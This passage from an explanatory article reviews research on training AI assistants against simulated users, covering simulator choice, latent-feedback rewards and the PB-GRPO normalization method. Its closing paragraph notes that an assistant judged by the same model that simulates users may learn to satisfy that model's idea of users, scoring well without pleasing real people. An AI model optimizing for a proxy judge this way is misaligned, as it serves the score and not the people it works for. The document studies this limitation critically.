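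A more capable role-playing model didn't significantly improve the assistant, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate on the requests from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user. The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on understanding the user. In this experiment, training with a poor model of people brought little benefit but did not make the assistant worse.

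Real users rarely say how well an assistant is doing. In the conversations that Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, a language model classified about 14% of users' reactions as criticism, 1% as praise and the rest as neutral. Naous and colleagues trained a simulator to write the user's private thoughts and a rating from 1 to 5 before each message. Assistants trained with these ratings as the reward were about as good as those trained with a separate judge, and training took less than half the computation. But a language model guessed the thoughts and ratings used to train the simulator, so if it misread the users, the mistake would affect both the simulated behaviour and the reward.

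Hidden preferences can also differ so much between users that the training signal becomes erratic. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the assistant try the same conversation several times and measures how far each score is above or below the average. It then divides each difference by the standard deviation of those few scores, which can exaggerate tiny differences. If four attempts score 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the best one is only 0.02 above average, but dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.014 turns that into 1.4.

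Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PB-GRPO*, instead use the spread across all simulated users with the same kind of hidden preference:

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the score of one attempt, μ is the average score for that user and opening message, σ is the spread for that kind of preference, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If σ is 0.1, the same attempt counts as only 0.2 units better.

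An assistant was trained with 128 simulated users, four for each of 32 hidden preferences, so it practised uncommon preferences as much as common ones. One user is worn out by her father comparing her to a successful cousin. She wants someone to listen, and she withdraws if the assistant gives advice. With 100 new users, the assistant satisfied the hidden preference in 63.8% of conversations, compared with 54.6% for ordinary GRPO and 38.5% for a method that uses one spread for everyone.

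These figures appear to come from one training run per method, and the preferences never change during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 both played the users and judged the results, and no people took part, so the assistant may have learned what satisfies Claude's idea of these users. Suh and colleagues' basic role-play assistant also improved greatly with its own simulator, but people liked it no better than the untrained one.
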